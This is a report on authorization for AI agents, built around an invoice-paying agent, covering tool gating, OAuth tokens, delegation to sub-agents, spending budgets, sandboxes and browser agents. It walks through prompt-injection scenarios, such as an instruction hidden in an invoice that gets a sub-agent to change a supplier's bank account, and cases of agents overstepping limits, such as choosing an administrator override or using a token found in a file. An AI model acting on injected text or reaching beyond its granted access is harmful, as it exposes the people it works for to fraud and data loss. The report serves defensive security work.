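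Suppose a user asks the agent to answer Dana's email about the budget. At first the agent sees only tools for finding and reading the email. The "send" tool appears once the draft exists and the recipient is confirmed. If the user had asked only for a summary, "send" would never appear, so an instruction hidden in the email could not make the agent send anything.

Iyer and Babu tested the gate with a program that obeyed every malicious instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible. All attacks succeeded when every tool was visible, 25% succeeded when only the next useful tool was visible, regardless of its risk, and none succeeded with the gate. Attacks on seven commercial and open models also succeeded 25% of the time without the risk check and never with it. The 25% comes from the test's design, in which 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, so the test confirms that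 the mechanism works but doesn't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

The number of false denials depended on λ. At 0.5, the gate selected the dangerous shortcut, then hid the tool because nobody had authorised it, and half of the tasks that needed an authorised risky action failed. At the default of 2, it selected the longer route and none of those tasks failed.

The method relies on people to write an accurate contract for every tool and to translate the user's request into a goal the gate can search for, both of which are difficult. The benchmark supplied both the contracts and the goals. Its contracts also show how easily an authorisation can become too weak. The tool that reads an email can establish the fact "deletion approved". Iyer and Babu specify that this fact must come from verified data or the user, not from the email's text, but a developer who built the tool carelessly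 would let the agent delete any email it reads.

### Can an attacker influence the policy writer?

If a model writes the policy, an attacker can try to manipulate that model instead of the agent. The usual defense is to give the policy model only trusted input, as Conseca does. This keeps the attacker from reaching the model directly, but deciding which input to trust is difficult.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype treats file names and email addresses as trusted, though they acknowledge that an address can be long enough to contain an instruction. The invoice agent has a similar weakness because suppliers name their own attachments. If the agent keeps those names when it files the invoices, an outsider's words end up in the list of files that the policy model reads. The user's request may not be safe either, since people paste text from web pages and emails into it. Zhu and colleagues therefore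 trust the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt.

Attackers could also exploit tool descriptions, which Conseca trusts even though an MCP server's descriptions come from whoever wrote the server. Yan built a separate program that uses a model to sort tools by their descriptions, so that a user's rule against deletion, for example, covers every tool that deletes. Even with honest descriptions, it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions and considers the program too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

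A policy writer restricted to trusted input has less information about the task. If the user says "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", it can't tell which actions to allow without reading the email. Blocking the actions makes the task fail, while allowing a wide range of them gives the same range to an attacker who can imitate the manager. Progent lets the policy grow only with approval, which returns the decision to a user who may be tired of approving things.

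The agent itself still reads everything. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes how a hijacked agent could predict the policy Conseca will write and propose a series of harmless-looking actions that together do what the attacker wants. It also objects that Conseca's guarantee assumes the policy writer is safe, which is much of what a defence should establish. When Iyer and Babu broke a similar assumption by letting the injected text forge the authorising facts, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from zero to 25%, the same as without the risk check.

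Restricting the input is still worthwhile, because an attacker then has to get text into a trusted field or work within the rules. But it doesn't prevent mistakes that models make without an attacker, such as the excessive scopes they chose in Zhu and colleagues' test. For the invoice agent, a model could draft the policy once and an administrator could correct it before use. An administrator couldn't review every policy for a general assistant that receives a different request every few minutes.

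### Agents that restrain themselves

Whoever writes the policy, it will often let the agent choose between several permitted tools. Yang and colleagues studied agents that choose stronger tools than they need, and in June 2026 reported testing two ways to improve that choice. The first was a system prompt instruction to prefer narrow permissions. It helped less once tools began to fail, even though it also told the agent to retry at the same permission level before moving up.

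They then trained three small Qwen models in two stages. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples of comparing the tools' permissions and retrying after a temporary error, then practised on new tasks for rewards. A model earned 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools, lost 1 point for using a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and received 0.3 points for using a powerful tool only after trying every ordinary one. The worked examples were essential, since one model trained on rewards alone learned almost nothing.

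After training, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool too early in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. The rate after training was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of it that reasons before acting. In one scenario, a user wanted to correct an article's publication time, but the usual tool was down for maintenance. The untrained Qwen3-4B switched to an administrator's override, while the trained one submitted an ordinary correction request, retried when it timed out, and succeeded. The models lost little general ability. The largest drop was on a test of tool selection, where Qwen3-4B fell from 79.4% to 76.1%.

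The training tasks were new to the models but followed the same pattern as the test, in which an ordinary tool fails once and works on the second attempt. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning that a retry always works, which isn't true of real services. The best of the three models still chose an overly powerful tool in almost one scenario in five. Training alone can't prevent an agent from using a powerful tool that the policy allows.

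## How does an agent receive authority, pass it on and lose it?

A policy that lets the invoice agent pay twelve invoices for one clerk works only if the bank and the accounting software can identify which agent is making a request and for whom. They have to rely on the credential sent with each request, so whose credential it is determines what they can check, record and later withdraw.

### Three arrangements for an agent's identity

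The quickest way to give an agent authority is to let it log in as its user. In the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a group of digital identity specialists calls this the most pressing security threat to agents today. Members reported that private equity firms let AI assistants use a partner's login to search email and documents before an acquisition, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs record the agent's work as a person's. These reports are anecdotal, but NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on public comments about its agent identity project, also describes the practice as common.

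Several agents and other programs can share a service account. Kalyanasundaram objects in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that engineers designed these accounts for stable connections between machines, so the accounts have no designated owner or expiry date. Alternatively, a company can give each agent its own identity and record the person the agent acts for.

| Arrangement | What the receiving service sees | What the log can prove | What the company can revoke |
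|---|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in as the clerk | The clerk | Someone or something used the clerk's credential | The clerk's credential, which locks out the clerk too |
| Programs share a service account | The account | Some program used the account's credential | The account, which stops every program that uses it |
| The agent has its own identity and acts for the clerk | The agent and the clerk | Someone or something used the credential of this agent, acting for this clerk | This clerk's grant to the agent, or the agent's whole identity |

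Suppose the bank's log shows a payment to a fraudster. If the agent logged in as the clerk, an investigator can't tell from the log which of them made the payment. If the agent used a shared account, the log doesn't show who asked for the payment or which program made it. If the agent has its own identity, the bank can suspend the agent while the clerk keeps working.

Kalyanasundaram recommends separate identities. He works for WSO2, which sells identity software, but NIST and the OpenID Foundation group recommend them too.

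Even a log that names both the agent and the clerk doesn't prove that the clerk wanted the payment. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that OAuth captures the user's consent only once, when the user grants access. The agent may then make hundreds of calls, including some the user didn't anticipate.

The log may not show how the agent was set up, either. According to the OpenID Foundation group, two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if their system prompts differ, and existing identity frameworks can't record that difference. If the manufacturer's administrator rewrites the invoice agent's prompt, the agent's identity will look the same to the bank.

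When an agent runs on a schedule with no user present, no user's permissions limit what it can do, so its own permissions have to be narrow. Kalyanasundaram would require every agent to have a named person or team accountable for it.

### What an access token contains

Once the clerk has signed in and approved the agent's request, the authorization server issues an access token, often a short signed document. One for the invoice agent might look like this when decoded:

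```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "aud": "accounting-server",
  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.read",
  "exp": 1791540900
}
```

The first three fields name the server that issued the token, the person who granted access and the program that requested it. The audience, "aud", is the service that should accept the token. The scope lists the permitted operations. The expiry time, "exp", is 10:15 UTC on 9 October 2026, written as a count of seconds since the start of 1970.

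The accounting server first checks the signature, which shows that the login server issued the token and that nobody has changed it since. It then checks the other fields. It refuses the token after 10:15, and it refuses a request to record an invoice because the scope covers only reading. The audience field prevents a dishonest service that receives the token from using it at any other service that trusts the same login server.

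Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST suggests a protocol called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which requires the agent to prove with each request that it also holds a private key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. But DPoP doesn't help against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has the key and signs the attacker's request.

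An agent may need a different token when it passes work to another agent or service. RFC 8693, the internet standard for token exchange, lets it request one. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents the clerk and one that represents itself, and the server can return a new token with the clerk as the subject and the agent as the "actor". The receiving service can then identify both. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the clerk, so a company that wants its logs to show both the clerk and the agent has to use the first kind of token.

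### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026, with only minor changes listed since. Authorization is still optional, but remote servers that support it should follow these rules, which include several firm requirements.

The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. The authorization server must use OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of OAuth with stricter security. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also prohibits servers from forwarding a client's token. If the company's file store relies on an outside search service, the file store must obtain a separate token for that service. Otherwise, every server along the chain could misuse the client's token.

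The July version added a check on who issued the response to an authorization request. A single client often connects to many MCP servers, which may use different authorization servers. An attacker who runs one of those authorization servers might trick the client into handing over a code or token issued by a legitimate one. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) describes this kind of attack as more prevalent when one client uses many servers. The client must now compare the issuer named in the response with the one it expected. Authorization servers "should" include the issuer in their responses but don't yet have to, so the client sometimes can't make the comparison.

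The rules on scope are weaker. A client should request only the scopes that the server specifies as required. If the server specifies none, the client should request every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to cover only basic functions. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the server's developer wrote that list.

If the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then request a token with more permissions, a procedure called step-up authorization. It requests the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any it still needs. The procedure has no step for giving a scope back, so an assistant that steps up to write one file can keep writing files until the token expires, even if the rest of its task only involves reading.

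Neither document explains how an agent should give a sub-agent less authority than it has itself.

### The rule for delegation

An agent should be able to do only what the user may do, what the operator permits and what the task needs. If U, O and T are these three sets of permissions, the agent's effective authority A is their intersection:

A = U ∩ O ∩ T

If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's authority S must be a subset of the agent's:

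S ⊆ A

Surapani and colleagues describe this as authority that can only shrink as it passes from the user to the tool. They also caution that real delegation doesn't always follow a simple chain, because agents may split work among several sub-agents or receive it from more than one source.

In this example, the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay this week's twelve approved invoices, worth 48,600 euros. One of them is for 11,500 euros, and the company doesn't let agents make payments above 10,000 euros. The table shows this first step of the delegation.

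| Permission | The clerk may | The operator permits | The task needs | The agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up suppliers | All 400 | All 400 | 12 | 12 |
| Pay approved invoices | Up to 20,000 euros each | Up to 10,000 euros each | 12 payments | 11 payments, 37,100 euros in total |
| Change a supplier's details | Yes | No | No | No |
| View the bank balance | No | Yes | No | No |

The agent can't pay the largest invoice, so the clerk has to pay it. The operator permits the agent to view the bank balance because the finance director also uses the agent, but the clerk can't use it to see a balance that the bank wouldn't show the clerk directly.

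In the second step, the invoice agent asks a checking agent to add up the amounts and sort the invoices by due date. The checking agent needs to read invoices, but it doesn't need suppliers' bank accounts or the power to pay. The invoice agent exchanges its token for a narrower one:

```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
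  },
  "aud": "accounting-server",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1791540300
}
```

The new token expires ten minutes earlier and no longer includes "suppliers.read". The outer "act" field names the checking agent, which is making the request, and the inner one names the agent that passed on the work. If the checking agent tries to read a supplier's bank account, the accounting server rejects the request.

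RFC 8693 requires services to base their decisions on the current actor and to treat earlier actors, recorded in the inner field, as information only. It doesn't require the new token's permissions to be a subset of the old one's, so the authorization server has to enforce that rule itself.

For limits that agents use up, such as a spending limit, the rule has to apply to the sub-agents' combined authority as well as to each sub-agent. Suppose the invoice agent divides the payments between two sub-agents and gives each its own limit of 37,100 euros. Neither has more authority than its parent, but together they could spend 74,200 euros. The invoice agent has to divide the limit between them, or the enforcement point has to keep one running total for both.

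### When a sub-agent has its own credential

Now suppose the checking agent also has a service account from an earlier project, with permission to change suppliers' details. An attacker hides an instruction to change the supplier's bank account in an invoice. The checking agent's delegated token doesn't allow this, so it uses the service account to make the change. When the invoice agent goes to pay the supplier, the payment passes the check on account numbers because the attacker's account is now the one on file.

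The delegated token complied with the subset rule throughout. But if C is the authority of the checking agent's own credential, the checking agent can actually use

S ∪ C

and narrowing S does nothing to limit C. The accounting system's log shows only that the service account changed a record. The OpenID Foundation group describes the same problem in longer chains, where the last service may see only that "Agent D" is making a request.

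An MCP server that calls another service is in a similar position, because the ban on forwarding tokens means it needs its own credential for that service. That credential may allow more than the original user could do. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper from October 2025, notes that MCP hadn't fully standardised how servers authenticate to other services, and that developers often wrote their own solutions.

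The OpenID Foundation group proposes "zero standing privilege", in which an agent has no lasting broad permissions. When the agent needs access, a gateway issues a short-lived token for one operation at one service. The manufacturer would have to remove the service account from the checking agent, or use a separate copy of the agent without that account for delegated work.

The rule is also hard to apply if an agent serves several people. The group's example is an agent in a chat channel whose twelve members have different permissions. If the agent is limited to what all twelve may do, it might not be able to do much. If it may do whatever any one of them may do, the most junior member can use the most senior member's access. OAuth is designed for one person granting access to one program, so it has no way to express either choice.

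### Why scopes are too coarse, and what might replace them

The checking agent's token still allows more than the task needs, because the scope "invoices.read" covers every invoice in the ledger and the agent needs only twelve. Services usually define a fixed list of scopes for all applications before anyone knows which invoices a particular clerk will want paid.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that NIST recommends considering, replaces a fixed label with a structured description. The invoice agent could ask to make one payment of 4,800 euros to one account, which would put the argument limits into the token itself. But the bank has to support these descriptions and check every payment against them. The request also has to contain the right details, which the manufacturer's accounting software can take from its list of approved invoices. A general assistant asked to "sort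 out my travel" has no such list.

When agents call one another in a chain, Transaction Tokens carry the details of the original request from one service to the next, so that each service can check whether a call still fits that request. The OpenID Foundation group expects the tokens to help with sub-agents but says that few systems use them yet.

South's white paper explains the basis for authenticated delegation, in which a service can verify both the agent and the person behind it. The agent first proves that it is a trusted program. The person then signs in separately, and the system records which permissions they chose to pass on. In the invoice example, this would show who delegated to whom and could expose an agent that claims to act for a clerk who never authorised it.

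A detailed token is less helpful for deciding what the person meant. The white paper points out that a button click shows fairly clearly what a user has agreed to, whereas an agent may receive a scanned invoice with a spoken command, or a long email thread with a one-line instruction. The agent has to interpret these before anyone can turn them into permissions, and a detailed token can still record a wrong interpretation.

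For actions outside the original grant, the white paper suggests asking the user through a separate channel, such as a phone notification, while the agent continues other work. The standard for this is Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which suits long tasks when the user is away. The OpenID Foundation group prefers rules that people set in advance, to avoid tiring them with prompts, though such rules did poorly in Yan's experiment.

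Of these proposals, structured requests seem the most useful for the invoice agent, because the company already knows whom it wants to pay. Authenticated delegation would make the log more reliable, but it wouldn't by itself reduce what the agent can reach.

### Revoking an agent's access

Cancelling an access token may not stop an agent, because the agent often also has a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The OpenID Foundation group warns that an agent may still have an active refresh token after it finishes its task.

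The company may also need to revoke sub-agents' tokens. RFC 8693 doesn't tie a new token to the one the agent exchanged for it, so revoking the invoice agent's token doesn't necessarily revoke the checking agent's. Kalyanasundaram recommends automatically removing every identity and permission derived from an agent when the agent is retired.

A revoked token may keep working until it expires, because some services check only the signature and expiry time and never contact the issuer. The alternative is introspection, in which the service checks the token with the issuer before accepting it. Revocation can then take effect almost at once, but every call takes longer and fails if the issuer is unavailable.

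Short token lifetimes limit the damage when a service doesn't check whether a token has been revoked. If the manufacturer discovers a hijacking five minutes after the agent received a token, the attacker can keep using a one-hour token for another 55 minutes, but a ten-minute token for only five. The OpenID Foundation group recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen live systems with tokens that lasted four months.

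Even a few minutes is long enough for serious damage, however, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed.

Very short token lifetimes also cause trouble in long tasks, because the agent keeps needing new tokens. A refresh token solves this but gives the agent a long-lived credential again. Kalyanasundaram suggests keeping the refresh token in a separate vault that gives the agent only new, narrowly scoped access tokens. The company can then stop the vault from issuing more tokens, but the vault becomes an attractive target for attackers.

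### NIST's guidance on protecting tokens

On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced IR 8587, its final guidelines on protecting tokens, produced with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They are mainly for federal agencies and their cloud providers. Jadhav (2026) describes them as voluntary in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack that NIST uses to show the danger of forged tokens. Foreign attackers stole a key that a commercial provider used to sign tokens, forged tokens with it and broke into government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The forged tokens had valid signatures, so narrowing the permissions of genuine tokens would not have stopped the attack.

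Under the guidelines, cloud providers therefore protect the signing keys and issue tokens securely, while customers configure the services, review permissions and manage access policies. The two have to cooperate when someone steals a token or a key. The manufacturer could limit the invoice agent's token for the accounting software, but would depend on the provider to keep anyone else from forging one.

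*CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidelines limit tokens to a one-hour lifetime and require each token to name its audience. MCP also requires an audience but only recommends short lifetimes, without giving a number. One hour is a clear improvement on four months but still much longer than the minutes the OpenID Foundation group wants for agents.

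The guidelines cover tokens that agents use but not the wider risks of agents. Jadhav reports that, according to the guidelines, tokens can't always be revoked across a whole system when services check them without asking a central service. The guidelines mainly cover tokens that the issuer signs with a private key and services check with a public key. Static API keys don't work this way, so the guidelines contain less about the biggest weakness of a company that gives its agents such keys.

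### Abandoned agents

Many agents remain in place after they are no longer needed. A trial ends, a new product replaces the old one, or the employee who installed the agent leaves, and nobody cancels the agent's credentials. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the invoice agent but leaves the old host program on its server. The bank has no reason to refuse the old credential, and nobody is reading the old agent's logs.

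Kalyanasundaram's remedy is a register that lists each agent's purpose, permissions and responsible person. The company regularly checks that each agent still needs its access and still has someone responsible for it, and retires the agent if not. When an employee leaves, an administrator can use the register to find every registered agent that belonged to them. The register can't include agents that employees installed on their own machines without telling anyone. The OpenID Foundation group says most organisations can't yet control such agents with their existing security tools.

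Forgotten credentials are dangerous even when no abandoned agent is running. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an orphaned credential and use it to get more access. The agent at PocketOS did something similar with a token it found in a file. The manufacturer's new invoice agent could find the old agent's bank credential on the shared server, and its own narrow token wouldn't stop it from using that credential.

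## What can still go wrong when every permission is respected?

The invoice agent can still cost the company money even if the manufacturer has cancelled every forgotten credential and the agent makes only calls that its policy allows. A permitted payment can be for the wrong amount, small payments can add up to a large sum, a broad tool can have effects that nobody listed, and a tool can change after the administrator approves it.

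### A permitted payment for the wrong amount

A supplier on file delivers parts worth 4,800 euros and emails an invoice for 7,800. The difference may be a typing error or fraud by someone at the supplier. The agent records the invoice, and a manager approves it along with the rest of the week's list. The agent then proposes to pay 7,800 euros to the supplier's account on file. The amount matches the approved invoice and is below the company's 10,000-euro limit for agents, so the policy enforcement point allows the payment and the company loses 3,000 euros.

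Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness in *ceLLMate*, their sandbox for browser agents. They write that permission systems "cannot prevent misuse of actions that are intentionally permitted by policy". If a policy lets an agent comment on a software project, their system doesn't examine the comments. Information-flow control might not stop the false payment either, because by Friday the amount comes from the accounting software, which the policy treats as a trusted source.

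The best remedy is to have the enforcement point check a fact that neither the supplier nor the model controls. The accounting software could compare each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived, and mark the invoice payable only if all three agree. This check doesn't depend on judging whether the payment serves its purpose. But the warehouse has to keep accurate records, and some bills, such as those for emergency repairs, have no purchase order.

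A person has to decide on some permitted actions. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval from the owner before payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders, while low-risk reads need only a narrow token and a log. The drawback is approval fatigue, and people who review every action still let some unrequested ones through, as Yan's participants did. A good approval request would show the amount, the recipient and the documents that led to the payment, and would let the approver correct the amount as well as accept or refuse the payment.

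The approver may also be working from an incomplete summary. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe an invented insurance application containing five facts that together justify a closer look. Several agents summarise the file in turn, each accurately but more briefly than the last. One keeps the size of an earlier loss but omits that the loss is still under investigation. The underwriter carefully reads the final version, which contains only one of the five facts, and approves the application.

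Kurady and colleagues propose keeping the original application and redoing the decision from it before the company commits itself. They concede that this can cost almost as much as making the decision without automation. Most of them appear to work for a company that sells controls for agents, and they report no experiments, so their example shows how the failure can happen but not how often it does. The manager can open the originals for a dozen invoices a week, but a company with thousands would have to choose which ones to open.

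### Small payments that add up

Kurady and colleagues also describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. In one day it makes three purchases of $90, each under the $100 limit, for a total of $270. A system that checks only individual purchases won't detect that the agent has exceeded its daily limit.

The same arithmetic applies to the invoice agent. If c is the cap on each payment and n is the number of payments, the most the company can lose is

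maximum loss = n × c

With a cumulative budget B for the period, it is

maximum loss = min(n × c, B)

Suppose an attacker controls the agent, and the only limit is the company's cap of 10,000 euros per payment. The table compares the possible loss under that cap with the possible loss under a weekly budget of 37,100 euros, the total of the eleven invoices the agent may pay this week.

| Payments in the week | Maximum loss with the cap alone | Maximum loss with the cap and the budget |
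|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 euros | 10,000 euros |
| 5 | 50,000 euros | 37,100 euros |
| 20 | 200,000 euros | 37,100 euros |
| 100 | 1,000,000 euros | 37,100 euros |

Limiting the agent to eleven payments without a budget would still put 110,000 euros at risk. A budget that equals the genuine bills also helps expose fraud, because every false payment leaves less for a real supplier, who is likely to complain. But a budget that renews each week only slows the loss. An attacker who went unnoticed for a year could take 52 times 37,100 euros, or about 1.9 million.

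A budget also needs a reliable running total. If the total resets each calendar week, an agent could spend the whole amount on Sunday and again on Monday. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, instead uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. Simultaneous payments can also exceed a budget. If 10,000 euros remain and two requests for 8,000 arrive at the same moment, both could pass a check against the same balance. AESP reserves the money in the same step as the check, so the second request fails. However, an agent under AESP can have several policies at once, and the protocol approves a payment if any of them permits it, so the real limit is set by the most generous policy that applies.

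A budget reliably limits an agent only if the software enforcing it is correct. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the software described in *Concordat* (2026) subtracts the sub-agent's share from the parent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could give a sub-agent minus $50 and be left with $150. The developers have fixed the error.

Besides keeping the running total, the company has to raise the budget in busy weeks and decide whom the total covers. If the limit is 10,000 euros a month per supplier, a fraudster on file under two names can collect 20,000.

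### When the check comes too early

A limit can also fail because the amount changes after the check. In another of Kurady and colleagues' insurance examples, a manager must review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the application proceeds automatically. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but no agent repeats the check. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a delivery surcharge added after the manager's approval. That is easy to prevent, because the enforcement point can check the final amount immediately before the payment.

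Some quantities are harder to recheck. Suppose an insurer's policy refers any application with three or more problems to a person. The first agent finds four. The second corrects an address, which settles one of them. The third removes a past loss as a duplicate, and the fourth judges a difference in floor area too small to matter. Only one problem remains, so no person sees the application. Every agent stayed within its authority, but together they made a decision that the policy reserved for a person.

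A program could recount the problems from the original documents, as long as the agents marked the ones they dismissed instead of deleting them. But deciding whether a difference matters takes judgement, and if a similar model makes that decision during the recount, it may repeat the mistake.

### Why accumulated use remains an unresolved gap

In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated use as one of two main unresolved gaps, along with enforcement while an agent runs. They are mainly concerned with information, which is harder to limit than money. A program can add up payments and compare the total with a limit, but facts have no common unit. An agent may read a hundred delivery notes without learning anything sensitive, yet learn of a planned takeover by combining two facts from different systems.

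Database researchers have long studied a simpler version of this problem. Someone who learns the total pay of ten employees, and then the total for nine of them, can work out the tenth person's salary, although neither total reveals it on its own. A database can guard against this by tracking the questions or adding small random errors to its answers. Surapani and colleagues point out that these defences don't transfer directly to agents, which combine emails, calendars and records by reasoning about them in ordinary language.

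Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms with the requirement that a task should limit what an agent can learn in total. Information-flow control and tokens that record an action's history met it partially, and the other eight didn't meet it at all. Two set-ups that companies can deploy now, MCP with OAuth and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, didn't meet it either. The ratings cover only the literature reviewed, so a private system might do better. The mechanisms fall short because they check a call, a credential or a flow of data, while the limit applies to everything the agent has learned, compared with what the task needed. Surapani and colleagues think closing the gap will take a new kind of authorization that evaluates whole sequences of work.

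Until then, a company can restrict which sources an agent may combine in one task, limit the number of queries, or have a person review sensitive conclusions. All of these make the agent less useful, since people often use agents to bring scattered information together.

### Tools that can do almost anything

Suppose the administrator gives the invoice agent a tool that runs code, so that it can add up a spreadsheet. The permission "may run code" does little to limit what the agent can affect, because a short program can read files, delete them, contact a web address or start other programs. In practice, the agent gains whatever access the account running the code has.

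A rule about the tool's arguments doesn't help much, because the argument is a program. Even if the enforcement point rejects any program containing a delete command, a program can assemble that command from harmless-looking pieces as it runs. Limits on the environment the program runs in are more dependable.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to the host machine and to other programs | Wrong results, and damage to anything inside the sandbox |
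| File restrictions | Reading a credential in an unrelated folder, overwriting records | Misuse of files the task needs |
| Network allowlist (a list of the only addresses the program may contact) | Sending data to an unknown address | Sending data or a harmful request to an approved address |

File restrictions could have kept the PocketOS agent from reading the token it found in an unrelated file. The invoice agent's code runner needs access to only one folder, and no network, to add up a spreadsheet. But if the code runner had to contact the bank, a sandbox couldn't detect a fraudulent payment, and neither could AgentBound's containers. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox may stop a command that erases a whole disk, but it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

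*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains this limit by comparing an operating system with a browser. The operating system can stop the browser from writing to certain folders, but it has no information about what happens on a web page. The browser has that information, so it controls which cookies go to which site. Agents lack such intermediate layers and turn a general request directly into low-level actions.

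Basic isolation need not be expensive. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that companies can build a sandbox from the firewall rules and network divisions they already use, as long as they check for open ports. Aaron Beardslee of the security vendor Securonix lets his agents contact only "very specific ports to a very specific target". However, somebody has to maintain the list of allowed ports and targets, and this approach doesn't suit an agent that researches topics on the open web.

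In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases of agents exceeding their assigned bounds. In October, according to the National Law Review, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of voluntary practices that includes least privilege. US federal agencies have used the term "super intelligence" for AI since autumn 2026.

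The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy agents can use them too. They include strict network allowlists, a monitored gateway for all traffic, and ways to stop an agent quickly. The agencies advise operators to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, so a port left open by mistake is a serious fault. The agencies' definition of a control incident covers only what an agent does without instruction. They count an action as instructed even when the agent is following an attacker's hidden instruction, so a company that plans only for control incidents would leave out prompt injection.

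### Browser and computer-use agents

Permission to use a browser is as broad as permission to run code. A browser agent clicks and types, often while logged in as its user, and the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that fine-grained tool policies don't suit such agents. Rules about clicks and keystrokes break when a page changes, and rules about purposes are hard to enforce because nothing connects a purpose to a particular click.

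Meng and colleagues found that blocking a single action doesn't work either. When they stopped an agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

Meng and colleagues' sandbox checks the requests that the browser sends to a website, whatever clicks produced them. A request to add a login key to a GitLab account has a recognisable form, so a policy can forbid it. A rule that allows purchases under $50 would still let an agent buy two $49 carts, so they added an optional limit on the number of purchases. They tested the sandbox on GitLab with scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent and attempted 12 attacks. Each attack needed an action that the policy prohibited, and the sandbox blocked all 12.

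The main drawback is that somebody, preferably the site's own developers, has to describe each website's requests. A model then selects the policies for the user's task, and the user confirms them. On shopping tasks with details such as a price limit, three leading models got both the policies and the details right in 81% to 97% of cases. Page navigation took 7% to 15% longer in a test on GitLab.

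*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a defense that doesn't depend on websites' cooperation. INTACT records who created each element of a page and what that element can do. It shows the model one element at a time, along with a log of the steps planned so far, so text in an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. A separate program rejects any step that the element doesn't support, such as clicking a plain heading, and asks the user before the agent acts on content from a third party.

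Iqbal placed attacks on 1,091 real web pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of them got past the planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. Those that got through could at most trigger a request for the user's consent, so stopping them depends on the user refusing. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks and slowed the agent, although Iqbal expects examining elements in parallel would remove most of the delay.

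INTACT also trusts everything the website itself delivers, which on many sites would include strangers' comments. It wouldn't treat such a comment as third-party content, though the comment still couldn't steer the agent's use of another element. Iqbal's test also leaves out attacks that span several pages.

Websites could instead offer agents tools. In June 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) announced a trial of WebMCP, which lets a site declare what its buttons and fields are for so that an agent doesn't have to guess. A policy could then refer to "place order" instead of a screen position. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group describes WebMCP as a draft, not an adopted standard. It would help only on sites that adopt it and describe their tools honestly. Chrome for Developers (2026) also warns in separate guidance that prompt injection remains possible.

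Agents that control a whole computer have another way around these checks. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that one task can use the screen, typed commands, a generated script and an MCP server. In its example, an agent is allowed to give someone read access to a code repository. The window for changing access has a check, but a typed command that does the same thing has none. Applying one policy to both may not be enough, because the agent might reuse an approval from the window for a command that grants more access by default. A company therefore has to find every route to a sensitive operation, or enforce the limit at the service that all the routes use.

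### Tools that change after approval

A tool's description can change after an administrator approves the tool. The host fetches descriptions from the MCP server each time it connects, so the server's developer can change them without touching the company's machines. Suppose the developer adds an instruction to the description of the invoice agent's "search files" tool to include supplier bank details in every query. The tool's name and permission stay the same, but the agent now sends those details to the server with each search.

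Web developers can guard against changes to an outside script by including in the page a fingerprint of the script, a short code computed from its contents. The browser won't run the script if the fingerprint no longer matches. Christodorescu and colleagues compare tool descriptions with such scripts. An agent's host could likewise store a fingerprint of every approved description and disable a tool when its description changes.

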